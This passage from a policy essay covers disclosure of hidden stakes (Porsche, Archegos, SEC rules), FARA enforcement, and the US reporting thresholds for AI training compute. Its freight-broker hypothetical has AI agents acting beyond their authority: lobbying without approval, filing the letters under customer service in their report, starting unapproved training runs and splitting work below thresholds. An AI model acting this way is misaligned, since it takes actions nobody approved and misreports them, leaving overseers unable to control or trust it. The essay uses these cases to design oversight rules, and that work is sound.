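BaFin, the German financial regulator, investigated and found no breach of the disclosure rules. Continental's board gave in that August, after Schaeffler raised its offer to €75 a share and promised to keep its stake below 50 percent for four years. The offer closed the week the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. Shareholders rushed to accept a price they could no longer get in the market, and Schaeffler and the banks helping it were left with about 90 percent of the company. By March 2009 Continental's shares traded below €20 and Schaeffler, with more than €10 billion of debt, was asking for state aid.

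Porsche used derivatives to hide much of its position in Volkswagen. It had been buying Volkswagen shares since 2005 and in March 2008 denied that it was aiming for 75 percent. On October 26, it announced that it held 42.6 percent of the voting shares and cash-settled options on another 31.5 percent. The options would pay Porsche if the share price rose, and the banks that sold them had bought shares to protect themselves. The state of Lower Saxony owned about 20 percent more and did not intend to sell, which left less than 6 percent for everyone else.

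Many hedge funds had borrowed Volkswagen shares and sold them, expecting to buy them back at a lower price. They had sold about 12 percent of the company, roughly twice the shares now available to buy. As they competed for those shares, the price rose from about €210 on Friday to more than €1,000 on Tuesday, and Volkswagen briefly became the most valuable company in the world. The funds lost an estimated €20 billion or more.

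Porsche's plan failed when its debts became too heavy during the financial crisis, and Volkswagen later took over Porsche's car business. A Stuttgart court acquitted Porsche's former chief executive and finance chief of market manipulation in 2016.

### Archegos

Archegos Capital Management managed the fortune of the New York investor Bill Hwang. It wanted share prices to rise, whereas the other investors wanted influence over the companies. According to US prosecutors, Hwang's invested wealth grew from about $1.5 billion to more than $35 billion in the year to March 2021, while the positions it supported grew from about $10 billion to more than $160 billion. Much of that was in total return swaps on a few companies, including the broadcaster ViacomCBS. An investor usually has to deposit only part of a swap's value, so Archegos could use each gain to take on larger positions.

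Archegos had no duty to disclose the swaps publicly, and its staff lied to the banks about how concentrated its holdings were. Each bank could see its own swaps with Archegos but not the similar swaps Archegos had with other banks. In late March ViacomCBS announced a sale of new shares, and its stock fell. The banks demanded more collateral, which Archegos could not provide, and then raced to sell the shares they held against its swaps. Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion, Nomura lost nearly $3 billion, and the banks together lost more than $10 billion. A jury convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation in 2024, and a judge sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

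These positions would have been revealed only if someone had added up Hwang's swaps across all the banks. In November 2021, eight months after the collapse, dealers began reporting such swaps to data repositories that regulators could access. A rule about control would not have revealed the positions, because Hwang was not seeking control.

### What Europe and the SEC changed

Since June 2009, British rules have counted cash-settled positions toward the stakes that investors must disclose in listed companies, starting at 3 percent. Britain already required disclosure above 1 percent in companies facing a takeover, and Kaplan noted in 2008 that this had not proved disastrous. Germany adopted its own rule in 2012. A 2013 EU directive extended the principle to every member state, covering instruments with an economic effect similar to owning shares, whether they are settled in cash or in shares.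 The directive would have covered both Schaeffler's swaps and Porsche's options.

In February 2022, the SEC proposed a narrower change that would have treated holders of cash-settled derivatives as beneficial owners if they held them to influence control of a company. The proposal excluded security-based swaps, the legal category that includes swaps on a single company's shares, so it would not have covered TCI. The SEC's *Modernization of Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023) dropped this change and offered guidance on the existing rule instead. It also cut the deadline for an initial Schedule 13D from ten days to five business days.

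As the law firm Hinckley Allen summarizes the guidance, a cash-settled derivative can make its holder a beneficial owner in three situations:

- It gives her power over votes or sales, by contract or otherwise.
- She uses it as part of a plan to avoid reporting.
- It gives her a right to acquire the shares within 60 days, or a right to acquire them that she holds in order to influence control.

The SEC had issued similar guidance for security-based swaps in 2011. An investor with swaps on 14 percent of a company's shares therefore still does not have to disclose them if she has no understanding with her banks and no plan to evade the rule. If she has to file a Schedule 13D for another reason, it must describe the swaps too.

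A separate proposal from the SEC (2022), rule 10B-1, would have directly covered swaps like those of TCI and Archegos. Anyone with a large enough security-based swap position would have had to report it, whether or not they wanted control. For swaps on shares, the main thresholds were $300 million or 5 percent of the class. According to AIMA, a trade association for hedge funds and similar investors, holders would also have had to report related positions, including any in the underlying shares, and the SEC would have published the reports.

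The SEC's *Withdrawal of Proposed Regulatory Actions* (2025) ended that plan in June 2025. The commission said it did not intend to issue a final rule and that any future attempt would start with a new proposal.

### The case against wider disclosure

An activist fund spends heavily on researching a company and campaigning for change, but every shareholder benefits if the price rises. Once the campaign becomes public, the price tends to rise before the fund has finished buying. The law firm Bartlit Beck argues that activists therefore need to invest secretly, and to invest enough to make their efforts pay. If disclosure comes too early, some campaigns will never start, and badly run companies will face less pressure.

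Critics of the 2022 proposal on derivatives also told the SEC that cash-settled contracts give their holders no say over votes and that banks would not ask a client how to vote, so public filings might suggest influence that did not exist. Others complained that the daily calculations would be complex, and one said the SEC had a "solution in search of a problem". In the CSX appeal, Winter had argued for precise rules because investors know what they leave out, while vague rules lead to years of litigation over information that soon goes out of date.

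The argument about activism is the strongest of these, though the activist's extra profit comes partly from shareholders who sell to her without knowing what she knows. It does little to justify letting Archegos keep its positions hidden, since Archegos was not running a campaign. Confidential reports to regulators could have revealed the risk from those positions without alerting other traders. The claim that swaps bring no influence is true of most swaps, but TCI's decision to move its swaps before a vote suggests that it is not true of all.

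### The freight broker's management contract

The 5 percent rule does not apply to the freight broker, which is unlisted and has a single shareholder. But its director could give up control by contract, just as a bank can give up the gains on shares it owns. For example, she could sign a ten-year management agreement with a software provider. The provider's agents would set prices, hire truckers and make payments, and the provider would take 90 percent of the profit as its fee. She would keep all the shares and remain the only director, so neither the share register nor the certificate of incorporation would change.

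Much like TCI's banks, she now has legal title to a business whose results mostly belong to someone else. She may have the right to cancel the agreement. But the company has no employees, and if the provider owns the software and keeps the customer records, canceling would stop the business the same day.

Schedule 13D requires investors to describe their contracts as well as report their shares. A similar form could require companies to disclose any agreement under which an outsider makes operating decisions or receives most of the profit. It should also require them to explain what would happen to the business if the agreement ended. TCI had no legal right to its banks' votes, so a form that covered only legal rights would have missed the influence TCI hoped to have.

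This form would reveal the management agreement, but not the version of the freight broker in which control drifted to the agents, because those agents work for the company itself and the director raised their payment limits without signing anything over to an outsider. The anti-evasion rule applied to TCI would not help either, because it requires a plan to avoid reporting. Kaplan had evidence of such a plan in emails about staying under 5 percent. An investigator at the freight broker would find only that a director had approved higher limits to keep the trucks moving.

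## The Foreign Agents Registration Act and decades of weak enforcement

The Foreign Agents Registration Act, or FARA, bases disclosure on a relationship, whereas ownership registries and the 5 percent rule rely mostly on countable facts such as shares and votes. Anyone who does political work in the United States for a foreign government, company or individual must register with the Justice Department, which publishes the details. An "agent" in this law is a person or organization that acts for someone else, called the principal. FARA is therefore closer than the other rules to the problem of drift, which also concerns whose wishes an organization is carrying out.

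Congress passed FARA in 1938, after a special committee found that Nazi Germany had built a propaganda network of American firms and citizens. Lawmakers hoped that a "spotlight of pitiless publicity" would discourage such work, according to FARA.us, a website run by the law firm Caplin & Drysdale. In the Second World War era, the government charged 61 people and organizations under the law and convicted 36. Criminal cases almost stopped after 1966, when Congress shifted the law's focus from propaganda to lobbying and required proof that the agent was acting on a foreign principal's wishes.

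### Who must register

A person becomes a foreign agent by acting "at the order, request, or under the direction or control" of a foreign principal and doing at least one of these things for it in the United States:

- trying to influence officials or the public on US policy or a foreign government's interests
- working as its publicist or political consultant
- collecting or handing out money for it
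- representing it before federal officials

FARA sets no minimum amount of activity for registration. Covington's *The Foreign Agents Registration Act (“FARA”)* (2026), a guide by a law firm that once won a FARA case against the Justice Department, notes that a person can be an agent without a contract or a fee. A foreign business partner's request for help in meeting an official could be enough.

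An agent must register within ten days of agreeing to act and attach any written agreement. Every six months it must report what it did and what money it received and spent. Material it distributes for the principal must carry a label identifying it as a foreign agent's work, and the Justice Department must receive a copy within 48 hours. Willful violations can bring up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, but prosecutors must prove the agent knew the law prohibited the conduct. For other violations, the department can only ask a court to order the agent to comply or stop.

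Three exemptions matter most. The commercial exemption covers private, nonpolitical business. A 2003 regulation extends it to political work that directly furthers a foreign company's business, unless a foreign government directs the work or the work directly promotes that government's interests. Lobbyists for foreign companies can instead register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, which requires less detail. Lawyers are exempt when they represent clients in court or in formal agency proceedings, but not when they lobby on policy.

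Foreign agents can claim an exemption without anyone's approval. An agent who is unsure can ask the Justice Department for an advisory opinion, but few do. Covington counts about 550 registrants and attributes the low number to the exemptions and to widespread noncompliance.

### The Inspector General's audit

The Justice Department Inspector General's *Audit of the National Security Division’s Enforcement and Administration* (2016) found seven criminal cases under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) between 1966 and 2015. One ended in a conviction at trial, two in guilty pleas to FARA charges, and two in guilty pleas to other charges. Courts dismissed the other two. The department had not sought a civil court order since 1991. Active registrations had fallen from 916 in 1987 to 360 at the end of 2014.

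The auditors also checked the files of 78 registrants. They chose the sample partly by risk, so its failure rates may be higher than those among registrants overall.

| Duty | Result in the sample |
|---|---|
| Register within ten days | 8 of 13 new registrants were late, one by 343 days |
| Report every six months | 39 of 78 registrants filed at least one report late or not at all |
| Report each new contract within ten days | 49 of 86 contracts were late, by an average of 57 days |
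| Submit materials within 48 hours | 278 of 457 dated items were late |
| Label materials | 234 of 498 items had no label |

The last two rows leave out one registrant that sent in 780 items, mostly in monthly batches.

People inside the Justice Department disagreed about what FARA was for. FBI agents saw it as a counterintelligence tool, whose prison terms could deter foreign influence or persuade a suspect to cooperate. They complained that the National Security Division, which has to approve charges, was slow and reluctant to do so. Officials there denied this and said the main goal was to get people to register and disclose their work. The FBI also counted cases under section 951, a separate criminal law against acting for a foreign government without notifying the attorney general, as FARA cases. The division called that law "espionage lite" and treated it separately. The Inspector General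 concluded that the department had no overall strategy for enforcing FARA.

### More prosecutions, with mixed results

The department became more aggressive after the audit and the special counsel's investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election. FARA.us describes these cases among others:

| Defendant | Principal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Manafort, former Trump campaign chairman | Ukraine's government and its ruling party | Pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2018; President Trump pardoned him |
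| Imaad Zuberi, political fundraiser | Sri Lanka's government | Pleaded guilty in 2019; received 12 years for this and other crimes |
| Elliott Broidy, former Trump fundraiser | A Malaysian financier | Pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2020; Trump pardoned him |
| Pras Michel, musician | The same financier and China | A jury convicted him in 2023; received 14 years for this and other crimes |
| David Rivera, former congressman | A subsidiary of Venezuela's state oil company | A jury convicted him in May 2026 |

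Other prosecutions failed. In 2019 a jury acquitted Gregory Craig, a former White House counsel, of misleading the department about his work for Ukraine. Another jury convicted Bijan Rafiekian, whose consulting firm had worked on a campaign to have a Turkish cleric extradited. The firm had registered late and named a Dutch company as its only foreign principal, but prosecutors said Turkish officials were behind the work. The trial judge overturned the verdict, an appeals court restored it, and prosecutors dropped the case in 2023.

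Prosecutors did best when defendants had clearly hidden what they were doing. Rivera and an associate used coded messages while working under a $50 million contract. Like TCI's emails, such messages show that people knew about a rule and meant to avoid it.

### The Wynn ruling

In May 2022 the Justice Department sued Steve Wynn, a casino developer, to make him register for lobbying the Trump administration on China's behalf in 2017. It was the first lawsuit of its kind in more than thirty years, according to Jenner & Block's *FARA Unit Enters Landmark DPAs to Resolve Lobbyists’ FARA Violations*. Wynn denied acting for China. A federal judge dismissed the suit that October.

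In 2024, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of *Attorney General v. Wynn*. It held that the duty to register ends when the agent stops working for the principal, so the department could no longer compel Wynn to file. The court relied on its 1987 ruling that the five-year limit on criminal charges starts with the agent's last act for the principal. Saul Ewing's *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2026) notes that the court later refused to rehear the case. The decision binds only courts in Washington, D.C., but much lobbying happens there.

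An agent who stays hidden until the job is finished can avoid ever filing, unless prosecutors can prove a willful violation within five years. Prosecutors can also obtain late disclosure through a settlement, as they did in January 2024, when two lobbyists, Barry Bennett and Douglas Watts, agreed to pay fines and correct old filings to avoid prosecution. Bennett's firm had registered as an agent of Qatar but left out a separate company that ran a $773,000 campaign against Saudi Arabia.

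### The 2025 memorandum and what followed

In a memorandum on February 5, 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi limited criminal charges under FARA and section 951 to conduct "similar to more traditional espionage by foreign government actors." She told the Justice Department's FARA unit to concentrate on civil enforcement, regulations and public guidance. The law firm Saul Ewing found no significant new FARA prosecutions in 2025. Prosecutors cited the memorandum when they dropped foreign-agent charges against Congressman Henry Cuellar, whom they had accused of taking bribes from Azerbaijan. President Trump later pardoned him on the remaining charges.

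Some older cases continued. The trial of Linda Sun, a former aide to New York's governor, ended with a hung jury in December 2025, and jury selection for a retrial is due in January 2027. In October 2026 the Justice Department agreed to drop its case against Sue Mi Terry, a former CIA analyst accused of working for South Korean intelligence, if she follows travel and contact restrictions for a year. Terry acknowledged accepting gifts and helping South Korean officers but admitted no wrongdoing, according to The Korea Times' *US to drop S. Korea intelligence case against ex-CIA analyst* (2026).

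There are signs that enforcement may increase. On September 16, 2026, the Department of Justice warned the public about penalties for unregistered agents. In *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents*, the law firm Wiley read the warning as a possible sign of more cases. The department's *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026) announced charges in November over alleged surveillance of a Silicon Valley defense company. That case fits Bondi's espionage test and is based on failure to notify the attorney general, the offense in section 951.

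In January 2025 the Justice Department proposed replacing the 2003 commercial exemption with a test of whether the "predominant interest" was foreign or domestic, judged from all the circumstances. Covington's *DOJ Signals it will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the department was considering a final rule that would adopt many of its proposals and widen the exemptions companies and law firms use. The department gave no date for the final rule and had not published one by early December.

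### Vague definitions or weak powers

One explanation for the weak enforcement is that the law is too vague for people to know whether it covers them. Few courts have interpreted the word "request", and the department's guidance has been erratic. Inside Political Law reported that the department posted 17 advisory opinions in October 2025 and then removed them. The vagueness also protects people who guess wrong, because a person who honestly thought an exemption applied has not willfully broken the law.

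But vagueness cannot explain the late filings, because registrants had already accepted that they were foreign agents, and those with new contracts had been through the process before. Prosecutions later increased and registrations rose from 360 to about 550 without Congress first rewriting the definition of an agent, so enforcement made a difference.

The other explanation is that the FARA unit had too few people and too little power. At the time of the audit, its eight staff processed filings, collected fees, carried out inspections and searched for unregistered agents. They searched mainly in publications, websites and lobbying reports. They sent letters to likely agents but could not demand documents. The department asked Congress for that power in 1991 and 1999 and did not get it. The unit sent about 130 letters in ten years, and 38 recipients registered.

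Some of the weak enforcement was a choice. Justice Department staff were reluctant to seek fines for late filing because they feared this would discourage people from registering. The department has also failed to follow through after deciding that someone was an agent. It told AJ+, a media outlet affiliated with Al Jazeera, to register within thirty days, and FARA.us' *FARA Enforcement Update 2025* reports that neither a registration nor a lawsuit followed.

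The unit's lack of investigative power matters most for agents who never register. Think tanks, campus groups and foreign media outlets usually told the unit that they acted independently, and some surely did. The evidence would be in private conversations with the foreign funder, and without access to those, the unit had little basis for challenging an organization's account of itself. A larger staff could pursue late reports but would still have trouble finding a request made in person.

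### The burden on lawful speech

Civil libertarians worry about giving the unit more power because the law's wording covers so much ordinary activity. Covington notes that FARA, read literally, could require charities, universities and ethnic associations to register. A US charity that, at a foreign partner's request, asks its supporters to back a refugee bill could have to open its records to inspectors and label its leaflets as the work of a foreign agent. Some groups would probably stop speaking. Whether the government may compel such labels is a separate constitutional question.

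The government has used FARA against unpopular speakers before. In 1951 it indicted the writer W.E.B. Du Bois and other officers of the Peace Information Center, which campaigned for a ban on nuclear weapons. A judge acquitted them after hearing the prosecution's case. In September 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to use the law against organizations with foreign ties as part of a campaign against political violence. The trade site Everything-PR's *DOJ FARA Warning* (2026) noted that the Justice Department's 2026 notice listed public demonstrations among the activities the law covers.

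This objection is persuasive against the law as written. The law arguably covers many charities that lax enforcement has spared, which leaves them dependent on prosecutors' restraint. The Inspector General thought the power to demand documents would be useful but warned that officials could abuse it. A law limited to paid work for foreign governments and political parties would be safer to enforce strictly, though it would miss unpaid favors and governments that act through private companies.

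### When an AI agent has to name its principal

Suppose a Mexican trucking company asks the freight broker's AI agents to help it oppose a new US border-inspection rule. The agents write to forty congressional offices and arrange two meetings. The freight broker may be a foreign agent under the Act, because acting at a foreign company's request is enough, or it may be exempt because the work furthers the trucking company's business. Someone has to decide within ten days whether the broker must register.

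In the well-supervised version, the director has never authorized lobbying, so the request comes to her and she can call a lawyer. In the drifted version, the AI agents handle the request themselves, and her weekly summary lists the letters under customer service. If the agents were wrong about the exemption, probably nobody has committed a crime, because the director cannot willfully break a law through letters she does not know about.

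A broader rule could require AI agents to name their principal whenever they deal with outsiders. If it applied only to agents "acting for another", the software or its operator would have to judge whether the agent was doing so, as lobbyists must under FARA. An agent pursuing its own project could classify the work as routine company business and declare nothing unusual. The trigger should instead be an event that an outsider can see, such as signing a contract, opening an account or making a payment. Limiting the duty to transactions would also exempt a charity that uses an AI agent only to write its newsletter.

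What a declaration must say matters as much as what triggers it. In both versions, the freight broker's agents would truthfully name the freight broker. Rafiekian's firm named a Dutch company, and prosecutors looked for the officials behind it. In the drifted company, though, there may be no one further up the chain who wanted the result. A better declaration would name the human who approved the transaction and give the date of approval, or state that no human approved it. A contractor hired by the agents could then check with the director.

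*Wynn* matters even more for software, because an operator can start an AI agent, use it for ten minutes and delete it. The duty should therefore fall on the operator and continue after the agent is deleted. Operators should also have to keep records for several years, as FARA already requires of its registrants. Civil fines that do not depend on willfulness would give the director a reason to find out what her agents are declaring. Banks and cloud providers could compare the declarations with their own customer records, so the agent's description of itself would not be the only evidence.

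## US federal reporting of AI training runs and compute clusters, 2023 to 2025

President Biden created the first federal reporting duty for AI developers in Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The duty depended mainly on numerical thresholds. A company had to report if it used more than a set number of operations to train a model, or if it had a large enough cluster of linked chips. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the Commerce Department had turned the reporting duty into a permanent rule.

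### What the order required

Section 4.2 of President Biden's executive order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports. Congress had passed no law on the subject, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which helps the president ensure that US industry can supply the national defense. The Act allows the government to demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony, including for studies of an industry's capabilities. Anyone who willfully refuses can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both.

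Part of the duty fell on companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to. These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One of the order's examples was a model that could escape human control through deception. The companies had to report:

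- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights (its learned parameters), and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous abilities and flaws, and what the company had done in response

Until the government published guidance on testing, the results had to cover any tests of whether the model could help someone make biological weapons, help someone break into software, or copy itself.

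Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large compute cluster also had to report its location and total computing power, even if they trained no models. Another part of section 4.2 dealt with foreign customers of US cloud providers.

Nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do before training it, so the order included numerical thresholds that applied until Commerce set its own. The main threshold was 10^26 operations used in training. For models trained mostly on biological sequences, such as DNA, it was 10^23. These models are usually much smaller than chatbots, but some could help design a dangerous organism. The threshold for clusters was a capacity of 10^20 operations per second.

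### How much computing the thresholds represent

Developers usually estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model learns from), and then by six. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Above 10^26? |
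|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | No |
| A hypothetical larger model | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for them the formula counts only those active parameters.

A cluster at the threshold can perform 10^20 operations per second, so at full use it would take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach 10^26 operations. Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum. At 40 percent of it, the same training would take about 29 days.

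Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip when Biden signed the order, can perform about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit number format then common for training, so a cluster at the threshold needs about 100,000 of them. The order did not specify a format, and the chip is twice as fast in a less precise 8-bit format, in which 50,000 would be enough. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was in operation worldwide at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of these.

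A model could meet its reporting threshold even if the cluster that trained it fell below the threshold for clusters. A cluster of 90,000 H100s, measured in the 16-bit format, would fall below the cluster threshold but could reach 10^26 operations in about 13 days at full use. A cluster of 10,000 would need 116 days. In both cases the developer would have to report the model, but the government would have no report from the cluster's owner to check the developer's report against.

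### The Commerce Department's proposal

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as likely developers on January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) called this a pilot. It announced a plan for permanent reporting that September, which would have worked as follows:

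1. Every quarter, a company would email BIS about any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those it planned for the next six months. A notice due on April 15 would cover plans up to October 15.
2. BIS would send the company questions about its training, weights, red-team results and other safety or security matters. The company would have 30 days to answer.
3. If an answer was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it. It would have seven days to answer any request for clarification.
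4. A company with no further activity to report would have to confirm this every quarter. It could stop after seven such quarters in a row.

Requiring companies to report training runs planned for the next six months would have let officials ask about a model before its training began. Filers do not have to report their plans on tax returns or the beneficial ownership form, but an investor filing a Schedule 13D does.

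In its proposal in the Federal Register (2024), BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. It noted that the training threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use"; it was aiming at the next generation of models. It estimated that all filers together would spend 5,000 hours a year on reporting, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. FinCEN had expected more than 32 million companies to file ownership reports, so the argument about burden that helped end domestic ownership reporting was much weaker for the BIS proposal.

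Secrecy was a more serious concern, because the answers would describe unreleased models and their weaknesses. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. The Defense Production Act bars officials from publishing such information unless the president decides that keeping it secret would be contrary to the national defense. This rule protected companies from competitors, but outside researchers could not have found errors in the filings the way Global Witness did in the British company register.

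BIS also changed some of the order's technical tests:

| | Executive order | BIS proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | A training run of more than 10^26 operations |
| Biological models | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster capacity | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 per second, "without sparsity" |
| Cluster location | One data center | No location test |
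| Network speed | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |

Without the location test, a company could no longer avoid reporting by splitting a cluster across neighboring buildings joined by a fast link. The higher network speed requirement, however, would have excluded clusters with slower links. Sparsity is a shortcut in which a chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Manufacturers often advertise the higher speed it allows, so BIS specified which figure to use. It also counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as in the formula above.

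Applying the threshold to training runs instead of models could have created a new loophole. BIS defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data, including fine-tuning after the main training, but did not say whether to add up the operations from successive runs on the same model. A developer could have used 7 × 10^25 operations in the first stage and 5 × 10^25 in the second, and argued that neither run crossed the threshold.

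### California's SB 1047

California's legislature passed its own bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It would initially have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, along with some expensive modified versions. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor each year and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. The bill also placed duties on compute providers and auditors, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes, while the narrower state laws that followed cover only developers. SB 1047 would also have protected employees who reported violations and required the state to update its definition of a covered model every year from 2027.

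Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, argued that the largest developers had already promised to test their models and that the law should hold them to that promise. OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models. Many investors and startup founders feared that the bill would make developers liable for what other people did with their models.

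Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected mainly to its size test, arguing that a small, specialized model might be as dangerous as a huge one, so a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a model would be used in a high-risk setting.

Newsom was right that the size test was weak, but that was a better reason to add a test of what models can do than to have no reporting. The federal reporting that OpenAI preferred ended less than four months after his veto. Newsom signed a narrower law in 2025. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not apply to a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI, which Wiener considers a mistake. By November 2026 Newsom was backing proposals for independent testing and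 emergency shutdowns, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Both resemble parts of the bill he vetoed.

### How the federal duty ended

Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office, but the measures from this period ended in different ways.

| Measure | Status | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 | Repealed | Trump revoked the whole order on January 20, 2025 |
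| Reporting under the BIS survey | Lapsed | BIS surveyed companies in early 2024, and no rule required them to keep reporting |
| BIS's quarterly reporting rule | Never adopted | BIS took comments until October 11, 2024, but issued no final rule |
| SB 1047 | Never adopted | Newsom vetoed it |

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that an order titled "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions" revoked Biden's order. The 2024 Republican platform had promised the revocation on the grounds that Biden's order held back innovation. Critics also complained that Biden was using a law about military supplies to regulate an industry without asking Congress.

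In its proposal, BIS had tried to answer the legal complaint. It argued that military contractors already used AI in aircraft, signals intelligence and cyber defense, and that the government could not rely on models without knowing how safe and secure they were. It also wanted to know whether enemies could use the models to develop weapons. The Act explicitly allows studies of industrial capacity, so a survey of who has large clusters fits it well. Indefinite quarterly reporting on the safety of commercial products is harder to describe as an industry study, and a company might have challenged that requirement in court if BIS had finalized the rule.

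The reporting duty was also easy to end because it relied on an executive order, which Trump could revoke with only a signature. By contrast, Treasury needed formal findings and the agreement of two other officials to exempt US companies from the Corporate Transparency Act, and twenty states are now challenging that exemption. Trump's revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but not the power to survey companies, which came from the Defense Production Act and a 2012 order delegating it to Commerce.

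Federal policy has since relied largely on voluntary cooperation. In June 2026 Trump asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to examine certain new models before other trusted partners receive them. The Congressional Research Service warned that this could leave gaps if major developers decline. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would create a new regulator within the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

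### Whether 10^26 still identifies the most capable models

Critics of compute thresholds got much better evidence in December 2026 than they had in 2024. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic would not have had to report those models under the 2023 thresholds. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, attributed much of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, which get more out of the same amount of computing.

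The disclosure surprised people who estimate training compute from the outside. One of them, Vladimir Nesov, explained his revised figures in a LessWrong discussion started by backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). He had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models had 650 billion active parameters and were trained on 120 tokens per parameter. By the formula, that is about 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold. His new guess is 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or about 7.3 × 10^25 operations. Since a well-informed outsider had put the models on the wrong side of the threshold, a regulator could not enforce it without access to developers' own records.

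Defenders of compute thresholds regard them as a first filter for identifying which developers must answer questions, with the danger to be judged later. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made this case in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). A developer can estimate its training compute before training starts, and an outsider with access to its records can check the figure, whereas dangerous abilities may show up only in tests of the finished model. Heim and Koessler accepted that compute is an imperfect measure of risk and should not determine on its own what a developer has to do.

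A compute threshold used as a first filter can miss many models and still identify the companies that make them. Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models, and Nesov thinks the largest ones probably did use more than 10^26 operations. A single run above the threshold would have required Anthropic to report under the BIS proposal. BIS could then have asked about the company's other models, because the list of topics covered any dual-use foundation model, although BIS said it intended the rule for models above the threshold. This defense is weaker for a company that trains all its models just below the threshold.

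Nesov also argues that the most dangerous abilities may still require a lot of computing. If one of Anthropic's top models needed 3 × 10^26 operations and new methods have since made training three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10^26 to match it. This supports the threshold only for now, because after another threefold improvement a developer could match the model with about 3 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold.

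Anthropic wants to keep the threshold but lower it. IT之家 reported that the company has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic believes it trains its models more efficiently. He also wants regulators to look at what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, since AI systems that improve algorithms could produce rapid progress without larger training runs.

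The investor David Sacks objects that a bill using the 10^25 threshold would eventually cover much smaller companies (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He is probably right, since chips get cheaper and Meta's Llama model was already well above that threshold in 2024. But if an H100 chip costs $2 an hour to rent and runs at 40 percent of its maximum speed, training a model with 10^25 operations costs about $14 million. A company that can spend that much can also afford to email a quarterly report. The objection is stronger against heavier duties, such as outside audits.

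Lowering the cluster threshold is less useful for finding secret training. In the LessWrong discussion, backslashN worried that efficient training undermines proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters, because a smaller, unmonitored cluster may soon be enough to build a dangerous model. Each reduction in the threshold would cover more owners who use their chips for ordinary work, giving inspectors more places to check.

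These arguments support compute thresholds as an easy way to find large developers, as long as someone keeps updating them. BIS and California both planned to update theirs, but the order was revoked and the bill vetoed before either could do so.

### What the reports would have shown about drift

The freight broker would never have had to file. At $2 an hour, its $1.2 million would rent an H100 for about 600,000 hours, enough for about 2.2 × 10^24 operations at the chip's full speed, or 2 percent of the training threshold. The threshold also counts only training, and the broker spends the money on running agents built on models that other companies trained, so those agents would add nothing to the total even if they took over every decision.

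An AI developer's reports could have been more informative, because BIS could have compared the developer's plans with what it did. For example, if AI agents at a laboratory could start training runs themselves, its January notice might list two runs planned before mid-July, and its April notice might list a third that had already finished. BIS could ask who approved the third run and when, and the laboratory would have to find a human who had made the decision. The extra run would not prove drift, because companies change their plans for many good reasons.

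The comparison would fail if the agents split the same work into smaller experiments below the threshold, which they might do simply because small experiments cost less. It would also be less useful if the agents wrote both the notices and the laboratory's internal plans, and the executive who sent the notices checked them only against those plans. BIS would then need records from whoever supplied the chips to learn how much computing the laboratory had actually used.

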